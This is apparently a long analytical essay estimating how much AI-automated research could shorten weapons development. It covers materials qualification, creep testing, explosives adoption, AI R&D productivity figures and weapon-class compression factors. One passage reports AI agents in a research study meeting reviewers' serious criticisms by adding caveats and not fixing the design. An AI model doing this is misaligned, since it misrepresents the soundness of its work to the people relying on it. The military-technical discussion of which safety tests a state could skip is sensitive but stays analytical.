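| Unlimited | 1,907 | 1,949 |

If engineers can't assume that the results follow a bell curve, they need at least 299 specimens for an A-basis value and 29 for a B-basis value, and they take the weakest result as the value. (The 299 successful missile flights come from the same calculation.) For metals, the American handbook of approved properties normally requires at least 100 specimens for an A-basis value. The usual sampling plans for composites, such as carbon fibre in resin, require 55 to 75 specimens for an A-basis value and 18 to 30 for a B-basis value. Engineers have to repeat this for each property, and often for several temperatures and moisture levels, so the total can run into thousands of specimens.

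Most of these tests are short, and a laboratory with enough machines could run them all within weeks. Producing the batches takes longer. Testing a hundred specimens from one ingot reveals little about the next, so the handbook requires specimens from ten separate production lots. QuesTek had only three lots when it used a computer model to predict M54's final design values. Because of that prediction, the Navy paid for three trial hook shanks before the steel was accepted into the handbook.

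This is good evidence that computation can shorten qualification as well as design, because it let the Navy start on components early. The Navy still needed the other lots. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on composites, *AC 23-20*, also calls for design values with a high degree of confidence "based on experimental evidence".

Engineers also test larger pieces, but far fewer of them. According to the FAA's *Laminate Statistical Allowable Generation for Fiber-Reinforced Composite Materials Lamina Variability Method*, they usually test most specimens at the simplest level, where they can cover different batches and environments. As they move up to complicated structures, they become more confident in their calculations and test fewer copies.

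Qualifying a small change to an approved material takes less work than qualifying a new material. When a manufacturer makes a minor change, NCAMP, an American centre that qualifies composites for shared use, compares new measurements with the existing set. Automated researchers who improved familiar materials in small steps could therefore reuse a lot of old data, but an entirely new material would need a full set of its own.

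### Damage that takes time

A new material has to be tested for how it weakens in service, as well as for its strength when made. One cause of weakening is fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loads. A machine that bends a specimen 50 times a second takes about 231 days to reach a billion cycles, while an ultrasonic machine working 20,000 times a second takes about 14 hours. But the faster test can heat the specimen, and it leaves salt water little time to act on a growing crack, so the result may be wrong for an aircraft used at sea.

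Corrosion tests have a similar weakness. Engineers can spray specimens with warm salt fog for weeks, but real parts are also exposed to sunshine, drying and dirt. The alloy that does best in the salt fog doesn't always do best on a ship. Propellants, seals and glues change chemically in storage. By a common rule of thumb, these reactions double in speed for every 10°C rise in temperature, so ten years at 25°C would correspond to about eleven months at 60°C. The rule works only if heat speeds up the reactions that matter and doesn't start others.

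Creep is the slow stretching of a material under heat and load. The blades in a jet engine's turbine spin so fast that the force can stretch them over thousands of hours until they crack. Testing a blade alloy for 10,000 hours takes almost 14 months. A tenfold speedup would shorten a twelve-year weapons programme to just over 14 months, so this test alone would take nearly all the available time.

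### Ten thousand hours in three days

Engineers shorten creep tests by raising the temperature. The Larson-Miller relation, which two General Electric engineers published in 1952, gives the exchange rate for a specimen under a fixed load:

T × (C + log₁₀ t) = constant

*T* is the temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273), and *t* is the time to failure in hours. *C* is a number that depends on the material and is often close to 20. Suppose engineers want to know whether an alloy will last 10,000 hours at 1,000 K. The logarithm of 10,000 is 4, so the left side is 1,000 × (20 + 4), or 24,000. At 1,100 K the total must be the same:

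20 + log₁₀ t = 24,000 ÷ 1,100 ≈ 21.8

The logarithm of the time is therefore about 1.82, so the time is about 66 hours. An extra 100 degrees shortens the test about 150-fold, from 14 months to under three days. At 1,200 K the formula gives one hour.

Engineers should be suspicious of that last figure, partly because it depends heavily on *C*. If *C* were actually 15, a specimen that lasted 66 hours at 1,100 K would last only about 3,200 hours at 1,000 K, less than a third of the prediction. Engineers can largely avoid this error by testing at several temperatures and working out *C* for their own alloy.

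A change in the cause of failure is harder to detect. Suppose creep would break the alloy after 10,000 hours at 1,000 K and after 66 hours at 1,100 K. Brittle particles also form slowly inside the alloy, and they would break it after 3,000 hours at 1,000 K and after 1,000 hours at 1,100 K, because heat speeds up their formation much less than it speeds up creep. In a test at 1,100 K, the specimen breaks from creep long before the particles would break it. In service at 1,000 K, the particles break the part after 3,000 hours, less than a third of the time the engineers expected.

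Power-station engineers had this problem with steels containing 9 to 12% chromium. Tiny particles help these steels resist creep, but over tens of thousands of hours a different kind of particle can grow and use them up. Extrapolation from shorter tests had overestimated the strength of some of these steels, so Japan had to lower the stresses it allowed for them in the 2000s.

Superintelligent researchers might do better by calculating which particles are likely to form, then looking for the first traces of them under an electron microscope after a few hundred hours instead of waiting for a specimen to break. This would work well for processes they had thought of. But to be sure what happens to a new alloy after 10,000 hours at its working temperature, they would still have to keep it there for that long.

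### Ceramics in a jet engine

Ceramic composites took longer than either of QuesTek's steels. They are made of ceramic fibres embedded in more ceramic, and they can withstand temperatures 300 to 400°F (about 170 to 220°C) higher than metal alloys can. Ordinary ceramic shatters when it cracks. In the composite, a thin coating on the fibres lets them slide a little, so they hold the material together when the ceramic around them cracks.

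Seishi Yajima invented the silicon carbide fibre in Japan in the 1970s, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Ceramic matrix composites take flight in LEAP jet engine*. The US Department of Energy began a development programme in 1992, and the first widely sold product came in 2016. It was the LEAP, an airliner engine that General Electric (GE) builds with the French company Safran. The engine had only one ceramic component, a stationary ring of segments that lines the hottest part of the turbine.

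Problems with manufacture and durability caused some of the delay. Depositing ceramic evenly from a gas could take six months for a part half an inch thick, until engineers at Oak Ridge cut this to hours by forcing the gas through the fibres. Companies coated early fibres with carbon, but the coating oxidised and thinned. Oak Ridge researchers exposed samples to hot, corrosive gases, examined the damage and recommended boron nitride instead.

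In 2001, scientists at the Institute for Defense Analyses wrote, "There may be more pigs flying than ceramics in the future" (quoted in Kennedy, 2019, *Ceramic Matrix Composite Technology is GE's Centerpiece Jet Propulsion Strategy*). GE spent more than $1.5 billion on ceramic matrix composites and proved them wrong. *Ceramic matrix composites taking flight at GE Aviation*, written by a GE engineer in the American Ceramic Society Bulletin, reports that the company derived statistical design values for more than 100 material curves. Regulators certified the ceramic part in May 2016.

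GE also tested the material for more than two million hours, including 40,000 in industrial gas turbines. Two million hours is about 228 years, so most of the tests must have run at the same time. More laboratories could have shortened that work, but it would still have taken several years to learn how a part behaves after several years in a working turbine.

Money was short as well. The government programme that ran from 1992 to 2002 had about $10 million a year, plus contributions from industry, and GE made most of its investment later. An emergency programme with automated researchers would surely have taken less than 24 years, though it's hard to say how much less.

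Ceramics also show that a new material can replace decades of gradual improvement. Krishan Luthra, who led GE's research on them, told Oak Ridge that engineers had raised the temperature metals can withstand by about 50°F a decade. At that pace, metals would have taken 60 to 80 years to gain another 300 to 400°F. Ceramics reached that increase 24 years after the government programme began, about three times as fast, without AI.

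### An explosive that waited

New explosives can take even longer to enter use, although they don't have to pass a creep test. The Navy chemist Arnold Nielsen first made CL-20 at China Lake in California in 1987, according to Defense Daily. It is more powerful than the explosives from the Second World War or earlier that most American weapons use, but the US military still hardly used it in 2026.

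In *Choosing Less Bang for Buck*, Hacker and Widenhouse (2026) attribute the limited use of CL-20 to strategy, cost and caution. After the Cold War, the Pentagon bought fewer munitions and had no rival that required stronger ones. CL-20 stayed expensive because manufacturers made it in small quantities, and orders were too few to justify larger plants. Meanwhile, the military focused on accuracy and on explosives less likely to go off by accident. Testing and certifying any new explosive also takes years.

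This pattern extends beyond CL-20. The National Academies estimate that even incremental improvements in explosives or propellants typically take a decade or longer to get from the laboratory into military stocks, and that more radical ones could take significantly longer.

The United States is moving slowly towards using CL-20 in its weapons. *It is time to reconsider the costs of new energetics* (Hacker, 2026) notes that Congress ordered pilot programmes to put it into three American weapons. The paper adds that Ukraine has already used weapons containing CL-20 successfully, and that Chinese and Russian weapons also contain it.

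Automated researchers wouldn't have removed most of this delay, because the chemistry was already known and the Pentagon didn't much want to pay for it. They might have made CL-20 cheaper. RDX, an explosive known since the 1890s, cost $1 to $2 a pound in early small-scale production. By the end of the Second World War, better manufacturing methods had brought the price of an RDX-based filling down to about 10 cents, in the same range as TNT.

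RDX also shows how much faster a government can move in wartime. The US Army had dismissed it in the 1920s as too expensive and too sensitive. After Pearl Harbor, the government agreed to a pilot plant in January 1942, and a huge factory in Tennessee was working by May 1943. The Navy accepted the risk of using RDX on torpedo planes, whose crews were already in great danger, but at first kept it out of torpedoes and depth charges on surface ships, in case enemy fire set them off.

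### What the robot chemists have made

The best-known claims for AI in materials concern discovery. In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures. DeepMind considered about 380,000 of them stable enough to be worth trying to make. The same week, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described A-Lab, in which robots mixed and heated powders while AI chose the recipes. Its developers reported making 41 new compounds from 58 attempts in 17 days.

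Other chemists soon challenged both results. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of GNoME's crystals in 2024 and found little evidence that they were new, credible and useful all at once. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues reanalysed A-Lab's measurements and argued that it had made no new materials. They thought its software had often mistaken known compounds, in which different atoms share the same positions at random, for new, more orderly ones. A-Lab did show that robots could run such a laboratory day and night, but it was much better at making powders than at identifying them.

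Results from 2025 are more convincing because they include measured performance. Microsoft's MatterGen proposes crystals to suit a required property. In a test of one such crystal, the measured stiffness was within about 20% of the target. At North Carolina State University, a robotic laboratory collected at least ten times as much data as before by measuring reactions continuously instead of waiting for each to finish.

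The CRESt system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) explored more than 900 chemical mixtures and ran 3,500 tests in three months. The best catalyst it found gave about nine times as much fuel-cell power per dollar as pure palladium. Another MIT team used machine learning to design an aluminium alloy for 3D printing, examining 40 possible recipes instead of more than a million. The printed alloy was about five times as strong as the same alloy cast conventionally.

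The aluminium alloy is the closest of these to something an aircraft could use. Its developers still had to show that other printers could make it reliably, that it varied little between batches and that it would survive years of fatigue and corrosion. The robot laboratories mostly test small samples soon after making them, so they speed up the work that took QuesTek eight months much more than the work that took the next six years.

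If somebody designed robots for qualification, they could machine specimens, load testing machines overnight and inspect every fracture. This would cut labour and queues, and the short tests might take weeks instead of months. AI could also help indirectly by discovering better materials. If it finds an alloy 20% stronger than a weapon needs, engineers can accept a very cautious design value and test fewer specimens.

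### What could a state at war skip?

A missile needs much less endurance than an airliner. According to Oak Ridge, future ceramic composites must withstand high temperatures for an hour or less in launch vehicles, thousands of hours in aircraft engines and more than 30,000 hours in power stations. If a motor burns for two minutes, engineers can test its material for two minutes at the real temperature, so they don't need the Larson-Miller relation.

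| Work | Could a state at war skip it for a missile? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Long creep tests | Yes | Very small |
| Long fatigue tests | Mostly, unless aircraft carry the missile on many flights | Cracks before launch |
| Ageing and corrosion tests | Yes, if it will fire the missiles within months | The whole stockpile fails together |
| Strength data from ten batches | Partly, by making parts thicker | One weak batch |
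| Safety tests on explosives | Some, at a price | An accident that kills crews |

Testing fewer specimens lowers the design strength surprisingly little. In the invented steel, the A-basis value from ten specimens is less than 3% below the value from 100, so a part would need to be only about 3% thicker. A state could also use B-basis values throughout without one missile in ten failing, because designers add a safety factor and few parts ever meet the highest load they are designed for. Skipping batches is more dangerous, since a fault at the steelworks could weaken hundreds of missiles at once and tests on earlier batches would not reveal it.

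Ageing is the most dangerous test to skip if the war doesn't come. A state that builds thousands of missiles to deter an enemy has to be able to rely on them for ten years or more. If the propellant cracks or a seal hardens in the fourth year, most of the missiles may fail for the same reason, and the state may not find out until it fires them. A sensible compromise is to keep testing samples while the missiles are in storage and replace the missiles if necessary, but until those tests are finished, the state would be relying on missiles that aren't fully qualified.

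Explosives can also kill the people who store and carry them. Accidents with munitions badly damaged several American aircraft carriers, and the Navy started a programme for less sensitive munitions in 1984. A cheap drone that soldiers launch from a field is a much better place to try a new explosive than a ship with thousands of people on board.

With automated researchers, dedicated furnaces and wartime rules, a new alloy for a missile that will be fired soon might take about a year to qualify. That allows a few months to make ten batches, a few more to test specimens and components, and some time to correct a mistake. It would cut the usual time, by QuesTek's figure, by a factor of 10 to 20. A material for the hot part of a reusable jet engine would probably take at least three years, because a failed 10,000-hour test followed by a successful one takes 28 months, before anybody has made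 a component. That would cut the usual time by a factor of three to seven.

Designers can avoid the wait by using materials that are already qualified, as Lockheed largely did with the engines of the U-2 and the F-117. The weapon may then be heavier, or fly more slowly to stay cool. That's acceptable for most drones and many missiles, but not for a weapon whose whole advantage depends on surviving temperatures that no existing material can withstand.

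## What has AI sped up so far?

If AI can speed up research, the effect should appear first in research on AI itself. The experiments run on computers, so researchers don't have to wait for parts to be forged or book a test range, and they also build the AI tools themselves.

### Inside the AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development its AI model, Claude, does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale developed by the research institute Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where people do everything, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

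Claude reached AL4 for 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and at least AL3 for more than 90%. It didn't reach AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured. Anthropic made these ratings itself, using internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic admits there is no standard method for such ratings and that letting AI judge AI's work is risky.

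The index measures who does the work, not how fast the research advances. If that 26% of the work had also taken 26% of the time, and Claude now did it instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74, by Amdahl's law).

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it didn't believe it was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's main internal platform that month. They weren't fully automated researchers, since people still directed most of what they did. The estimate is vague, but it is notably low given how many agents the company was using and how few physical experiments its field requires.

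OpenAI published its own update on automating research in early September, as Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Also relying on its own measurement, OpenAI claimed to have built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still choose what to work on.

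The gains at Anthropic look much larger when measured by code output. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June, reports that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average between 2021 and 2025. In a survey for one of the company's 2026 models, staff said they were about four times as productive, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Anthropic estimates that the gain for research as a whole is less than twofold.

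These figures come from different months and methods, so nobody should read too much into the exact steps. But there is a plausible reason for the decline. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck once Claude was writing so much, and that Anthropic itself called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law. If coding really became eight times faster and research less than twice as fast, coding can't have taken up more than about 57% of the original research time. (Some of the extra code may also be padding, in which case coding sped up by less than eightfold.)

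The fourfold figure is the least reliable, because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. They took 19% longer on tasks where they were allowed to use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but programmers probably still misjudge how much AI helps them.

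*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests less subjective measures, including how researchers divide their time and the share of a company's research budget spent on equipment rather than people. It also notes that most benchmarks test software engineering and rarely test whether AI can think of good research ideas or choose between them.

### Six days with somebody else's question

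Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested that neglected part. They gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's new data differ from the data it learned from. Each agent had six days, $3,000 worth of AI use and a separate budget for chips to run experiments. The original researchers then graded the results as if reviewing for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

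The agents did practically all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. A person had to fix only one software bug. This was a surprise, because nine of the 11 collaborators who had predicted how the agents would fail expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

But the reviewers firmly rejected both papers, scoring them two and one out of six. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the human researchers' own, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents added caveats to their conclusions instead of starting again with a better design.

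The agents in this test had plenty of experiments and used them badly. This bears directly on the hope, shared by Aschenbrenner, MacAskill and Moorhouse, that automated researchers would make up for scarce experiments by choosing them well. A missile programme that gave up on a good engine after one poorly planned firing, or failed to notice that a test was too small to give a conclusive result, would lose months each time.

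The evidence is limited to five runs, two of them pilots. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. Most of the runs used Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when tested on one of the questions. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer ones. The results show that AI agents in mid-2026 were much better at carrying out research than at deciding what was worth doing, but the latter could improve quickly.

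### Is the improvement feeding itself?

Even a modest speed-up could grow if better AI made the next AI arrive sooner. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without any more people or chips. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

return to research × effect of AI on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1

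The estimated return to research is about 1, because algorithms have been getting three times as efficient each year while research effort has roughly tripled. The last number is about 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. The middle number therefore has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

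Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual effect at about 9% since coding agents appeared. That makes the product about 0.6, so better AI adds to progress but can't sustain an acceleration by itself. They call this a rough calculation. It relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and the companies publish almost nothing about what they spend running AI for research. They think the effect has been growing, and don't rule out crossing the threshold soon.

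Crossing it wouldn't necessarily help weapons engineers much. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow abilities, which improve algorithms, and broad ones, which are useful across the economy. AI could improve very quickly at work that a computer can check within minutes, such as making a program run faster, but more slowly at work whose results take longer to judge. Much of missile engineering takes longer to judge because somebody has to fire the missile to find out whether the design works.

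They also expect temporary growth spurts, because AI will probably improve some algorithms much more than others, and the less improved ones will then limit overall progress. So a year of very fast progress in AI research would be weak evidence about the pace of progress over the following decade.

### More code, but not much more software

Outside the AI companies, much of the gain in writing code is also lost before products are released. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180%, while releases rose by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise in proportion either.

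*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected productivity to rise by 1.4% over the next three.

If most of the gain disappears even in software, hardware may keep even less of it, though that doesn't necessarily follow. A software company can copy a finished program for free, release it the same afternoon and fix a fault the next day. A missile maker can do none of these things, so little of the gain might be left by the time an engineer has built, fired and corrected a new rocket motor.

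That conclusion is probably right for today's tools, but the figures don't prove it. Programmers may not want to release more often, or may be using AI to tidy up old code. The number of releases also doesn't measure their quality. And some hardware teams might gain more than software teams, if the only thing delaying their prototype is a design from a few overworked specialists. Still, the figures do show that a large increase in activity doesn't necessarily bring an equally large increase in finished products.

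### Faster tasks in defence

Defence has several striking examples of faster work, but "faster" can mean different things. AI can speed up a *task*, such as a calculation; a *component*, so that a working part or test vehicle exists sooner; or a *programme*, so that the whole weapon is ready sooner.

The clearest recent figures for a task come from military operations rather than weapons development. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes the Pentagon's Maven system, which helps analysts find and process targets. An official said the system went from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000 with image recognition, and then to 5,000 once Claude was added. In the first 38 days of its war with Iran, the United States struck more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. If the official's figures are right, Maven could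 process about 15 times as many targets as the military struck. Aircraft, munitions and human decisions presumably limited the pace of strikes by then, though commanders also have good reasons not to strike every target on a list.

| What became faster | Reported change | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Processing targets with Maven | At least 50 times as many a day | Task |
| Warhead design calculations at Los Alamos and Livermore | 20 times as fast | Task |
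| Code per engineer at Anthropic | 8 times as much | Task |
| Sandia's Aires Tide test vehicle | 5 months instead of about 24 | Component |
| Anthropic's AI research | Faster, but less than twice as fast | Whole research effort |
| A major weapon, from start to qualified design | No clear public example | Programme |

Aires Tide comes closest to what Aschenbrenner has in mind, since engineers produced a physical vehicle almost five times faster. But it is a test vehicle, so it didn't have to meet the requirements of a weapon. The catalysts and alloys from robotic laboratories didn't have to meet them either.

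AI has improved some weapons more clearly than it has sped up their development. A Ukrainian company sells a guidance module for about $300 that keeps a small drone on course after its pilot loses contact. Steckler cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. This gain came from adding software and a small computer to existing drones.

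In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, in which the Department of Energy is connecting its supercomputers, scientific data and automated laboratories with AI. The department, which also runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. This target doesn't assume superintelligence. Still, it is a factor of two, set by a programme built to promote AI in science, while Aschenbrenner's claim requires a factor of ten for weapons.

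*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, the Los Alamos paper with the two clocks, warns that AI could upset the timelines defence planners rely on. The examples here fit that warning, but they come from only the first year or two of useful AI agents. A programme that began using such agents in 2025 would normally finish in the mid-2030s, so even one shortened by AI could hardly be complete yet. The lack of a completed example is therefore weak evidence that AI can't shorten a whole programme.

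### A quick copy and a slow helicopter

Weapons programmes can already move fast without AI. SpektreWorks, an American firm with perhaps 15 employees, won a contract in summer 2025 for a cheap attack drone called LUCAS. US forces were using it in combat less than a year later, after a contract of only $30 million. Steckler credits the small specialised firm and a flexible funding programme, not AI. LUCAS is also a reverse-engineered version of Iran's Shahed drone, so the firm was working from an existing weapon.

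The Navy's MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed surveillance helicopter, began almost as quickly. Northrop Grumman won the contract in 2012 after an urgent request and flew the first one, adapted from a commercial Bell helicopter, a year later. But the Navy didn't clear it for operations until 2019, after six more years of development and testing, and decided in 2024 to retire the fleet.

If automated researchers had removed the whole first year of the Fire Scout programme, they would have cut it from seven years to six, a compression factor of less than 1.2. They would probably have saved more than that, because engineers were also correcting faults and changing software during the six years of testing. But most of the savings would have had to come from those six years, and the evidence from AI companies is least helpful for that part of development.

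Steckler also cites a RAND report in which testing accounts for 21% of development spending for fixed-wing aircraft and 15% for guided weapons. If testing took up the same share of development time, and nobody could shorten it, the compression factor could never exceed about 4.8 for aircraft and 6.7 for guided weapons. However, testing's share of time doesn't closely match its share of spending. Flight tests and repairs took up more than two-thirds of the F-35's development time, so the real limit may be lower.

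Ukraine shows that a government can drastically shorten testing when it has to. Testing and approving an uncrewed system took one to two years before 2022 and can now take as little as two weeks, which is 26 to 52 times as fast. The speedup came from lowering standards for cheap drones, not from AI. Ukraine could accept lower standards because, as one soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

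That approach works much less well for expensive or autonomous weapons, and rushing weapons into production has caused problems before. The United States began producing the B-29 bomber before testing was complete, and according to Steckler it lost more of them to engine trouble than to the enemy.

### Why armies are slow to adopt AI

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, much as electricity did. They separate the invention of an AI method from the products that use it and from the spread of those products through organisations. Each stage has its own pace, and the last depends on how quickly people can change their habits, rules and workplaces. (Both also worked on the test with the two unpublished papers, so their general view of AI may have influenced its design.)

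They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a program that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's own checks, but when researchers examined it in a hospital, it missed two-thirds of the cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. After experiences like that, hospitals want more evidence before they trust the next program.

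Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their argument because much of it is secret and armed forces work differently from other organisations. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, studied military AI by interviewing people in the Pentagon, the defence industry and the Ukrainian forces. Using autonomous drones as his example, he identifies eight barriers that slow the US military's adoption of AI.

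Some of the eight don't affect the time it takes to get a qualified design and delay only the use of a weapon that already works. The right-hand column below summarises what Steckler thinks a major war would change.

| Barrier | Does it delay a qualified design? | In a major war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Yes | More money and talent, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Military culture | Partly, by delaying the decision to start | Gives way once losses mount |
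| Bureaucracy | Yes | Shrinks quickly |
| Politics | Yes, through unstable funding | Among the first to go |
| Industry | Yes, through scarce parts | Grows, but some parts take years to replace |
| Testing | Yes | Faster, down to a minimum of safety |
| Fitting the weapon into units | Hardly | Still takes months or years |
| Human control over its use | Hardly | Mostly remains |

A determined government could remove much of the delay caused by politics and paperwork, as the Manhattan Project and Polaris suggest. Delays from industry and testing are harder to remove. American drones still depend on China for batteries, rare earth minerals and many simple chips, and Ukraine has spent years trying to replace its Chinese parts but has not fully succeeded.

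The AI boom has made prototypes of uncrewed ships harder to build. Blue Water Autonomy, a start-up that makes these ships, told Steckler that shipbuilders are competing for engines with the builders of AI data centres, who want them for generators. A country that raced to build millions of automated researchers could face this problem on a much larger scale.

Testing also depends on people, and the Pentagon has fewer people to do it. In May 2025 it ordered cuts of nearly 74% to the staff of its independent testing office and 80% to the office's budget. Some weapons may get through testing sooner as a result. But if automated researchers produced ten times as many designs, the office would have to judge them with about a quarter of its former staff, unless the government rehired people or trusted AI to do the judging.

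Distrust of AI can also delay the use of a finished weapon. During the fighting with the Houthis in 2024, an American warship's captain put off installing an AI-based software update because he wasn't sure how the system would behave in combat. Such caution slows use more than development, but it would slow development too if the officials who approve new designs had similar doubts about an AI's calculations.

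### What assistants can't tell us about automated researchers

However, all this evidence concerns AI assistants. An automated researcher could do the whole job without waiting for a person to read its code, choose the next experiment or approve its plan. If people are the bottleneck now, the gains could remain small for years and then rise suddenly when AI no longer needs people. The share of work at Anthropic that Claude leads rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, so this might happen soon.

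The reply is strong where research consists of thinking. In Jones's model of a laboratory, the large gains come only after AI has taken over most of the researchers' tasks. We would expect a speed-up of less than two in 2026 whether a much larger one was coming or progress was about to stall, so today's modest gains can't settle whether automated researchers will matter.

The reply also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in one respect, because a weapons laboratory doesn't have to wait for AI to spread through the whole economy. One ministry, one contractor and one test range are enough to start, and a government that fears a rival may accept risks that no hospital would.

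Evidence about physical delays doesn't go out of date when AI improves, unless better AI makes the tests themselves unnecessary. The Navy would have needed flight hours to find out whether the Fire Scout was reliable, no matter who designed it, and a shipyard needs an engine however good its drawings are.

Records of test programmes would be better evidence of whether AI is shortening weapons development than another survey of programmers. If it is starting to, engineers should need fewer failed flights before the first success and less time between a failure and the next attempt. Defence ministries and their contractors already collect both numbers and could compare teams that use AI heavily with similar teams that don't.

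## Which weapons would come sooner, and which later?

AI would probably speed up the development of some weapons long before others. A programmer can test a change to software hundreds of times a day, while a shipyard takes years to build a submarine.

In a programme made up of test cycles, the compression factor depends on how many cycles better design can save, and on how much of each cycle is physical work. If thinking takes no time and the physical work goes no faster than before, then:

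compression factor = (usual number of cycles ÷ number still needed) ÷ physical share of a cycle

The hypothetical missile programme went from nine cycles to four, and physical work took up half of each cycle, so the speed-up was (9 ÷ 4) ÷ ½ = 4.5. Suppose engineers updating an existing drone's software spend six days of each cycle writing and checking code, and one day loading it and flying. Physical work is one-seventh of the cycle, so if the coding and checking took no time, the update would be finished seven times as fast. Halving the number of cycles as well would raise the speed-up to 14.

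| Class of weapon | Main physical step | One test cycle | Trust in simulation | Compression factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber tools | Running the tool on copies of real systems | Minutes to days | High if the copy is exact | 10 or more |
| Software for existing drones, sensors and jammers | Trying it in the air or against real signals | Days to weeks | High, except for the enemy's reactions | 5 to 15 |
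| Small new drones | Building and flying cheap prototypes | Weeks | Fairly high, and real flights are cheap | 3 to 8 |
| Missiles | Making and firing test missiles | 3 to 16 months | High between past measurements, low beyond them | 3 to 6 |
| Large aircraft | Building prototypes and flying them for thousands of hours | Months for a change, years for a new prototype | High in ordinary flight, lower at the limits | 2 to 3 |
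| Submarines | Building the first boat | Months for parts on land, years for a boat | Fairly high, because navies test many parts on land | 1.5 to 2 |
| New nuclear weapons | Non-nuclear experiments and making special materials | Months to years | High close to tested designs, low elsewhere | 1.5 to 3, near tested designs only |
| Missile defences | Intercepting realistic targets | Months to years | High for flight paths, low for unknown decoys | 1.5 to 3 for a complete system |

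The factors in the last column are judgements, not published estimates. They measure automated researchers against a well-run human programme held to the same standards, so they exclude any time a government could save by cutting paperwork or accepting worse weapons. They also assume that laboratories and test ranges have had a few years to expand, and the lower figures are more likely until then. The cycle lengths for drones and missiles are based on programmes such as the Lancet, THAAD and HTV-2, while the others are rough estimates.

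Only the first two classes can reach a tenfold speedup. The range for missiles is around the invented programme's 4.5, and missiles that need a new heat-resistant material are near the bottom of it. A close relative of an existing missile might need only one or two cycles, but it wouldn't have needed nine at the usual pace either, so there is less time to save.

Estimating a range of years for a radically new nuclear warhead makes little sense. The timing depends mainly on whether the government resumes explosive tests, since stockpile stewardship has mostly shown that scientists can maintain old designs without them.

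### Fast fields and slow parts

MacAskill and Moorhouse might reply that a few slow classes of weapon hardly matter. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, fast fields make up for slow ones on average, and the same averaging works for an arsenal. If a military is developing ten classes of weapon, and four advance at ten times the usual pace while the other six advance at twice that pace, its weapons advance on average 5.2 times as fast as usual.

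A single weapon still can't be finished until its slowest part is ready, but an army can use new drones alongside old tanks. How much an army is limited by the weapons that take longer to develop depends on its mission. An army that only has to stop tanks from crossing a river may need little more than better drones and jammers. An army that has to cross an ocean needs ships and aircraft, which AI would take much longer to improve.

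A state may therefore gain a real advantage from the weapons that can be developed quickly, even without the others. If the estimates are right, AI-assisted navigation in Ukraine lets the same number of drones score between 3.5 and eight times as many hits, without a new airframe or motor. Automated researchers could look for similar improvements in every weapon a country already owns. This may well be the quickest way for AI to change a military balance, and it doesn't require decades of progress in hardware.

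But rivals can often respond quickly in the same classes of weapons, as drone makers in Ukraine and Russia do. If both sides have good AI, a lead in jamming software may last only days. It could last much longer against an opponent without automated researchers, because the opponent would still be working on a response to one change when the next arrived.

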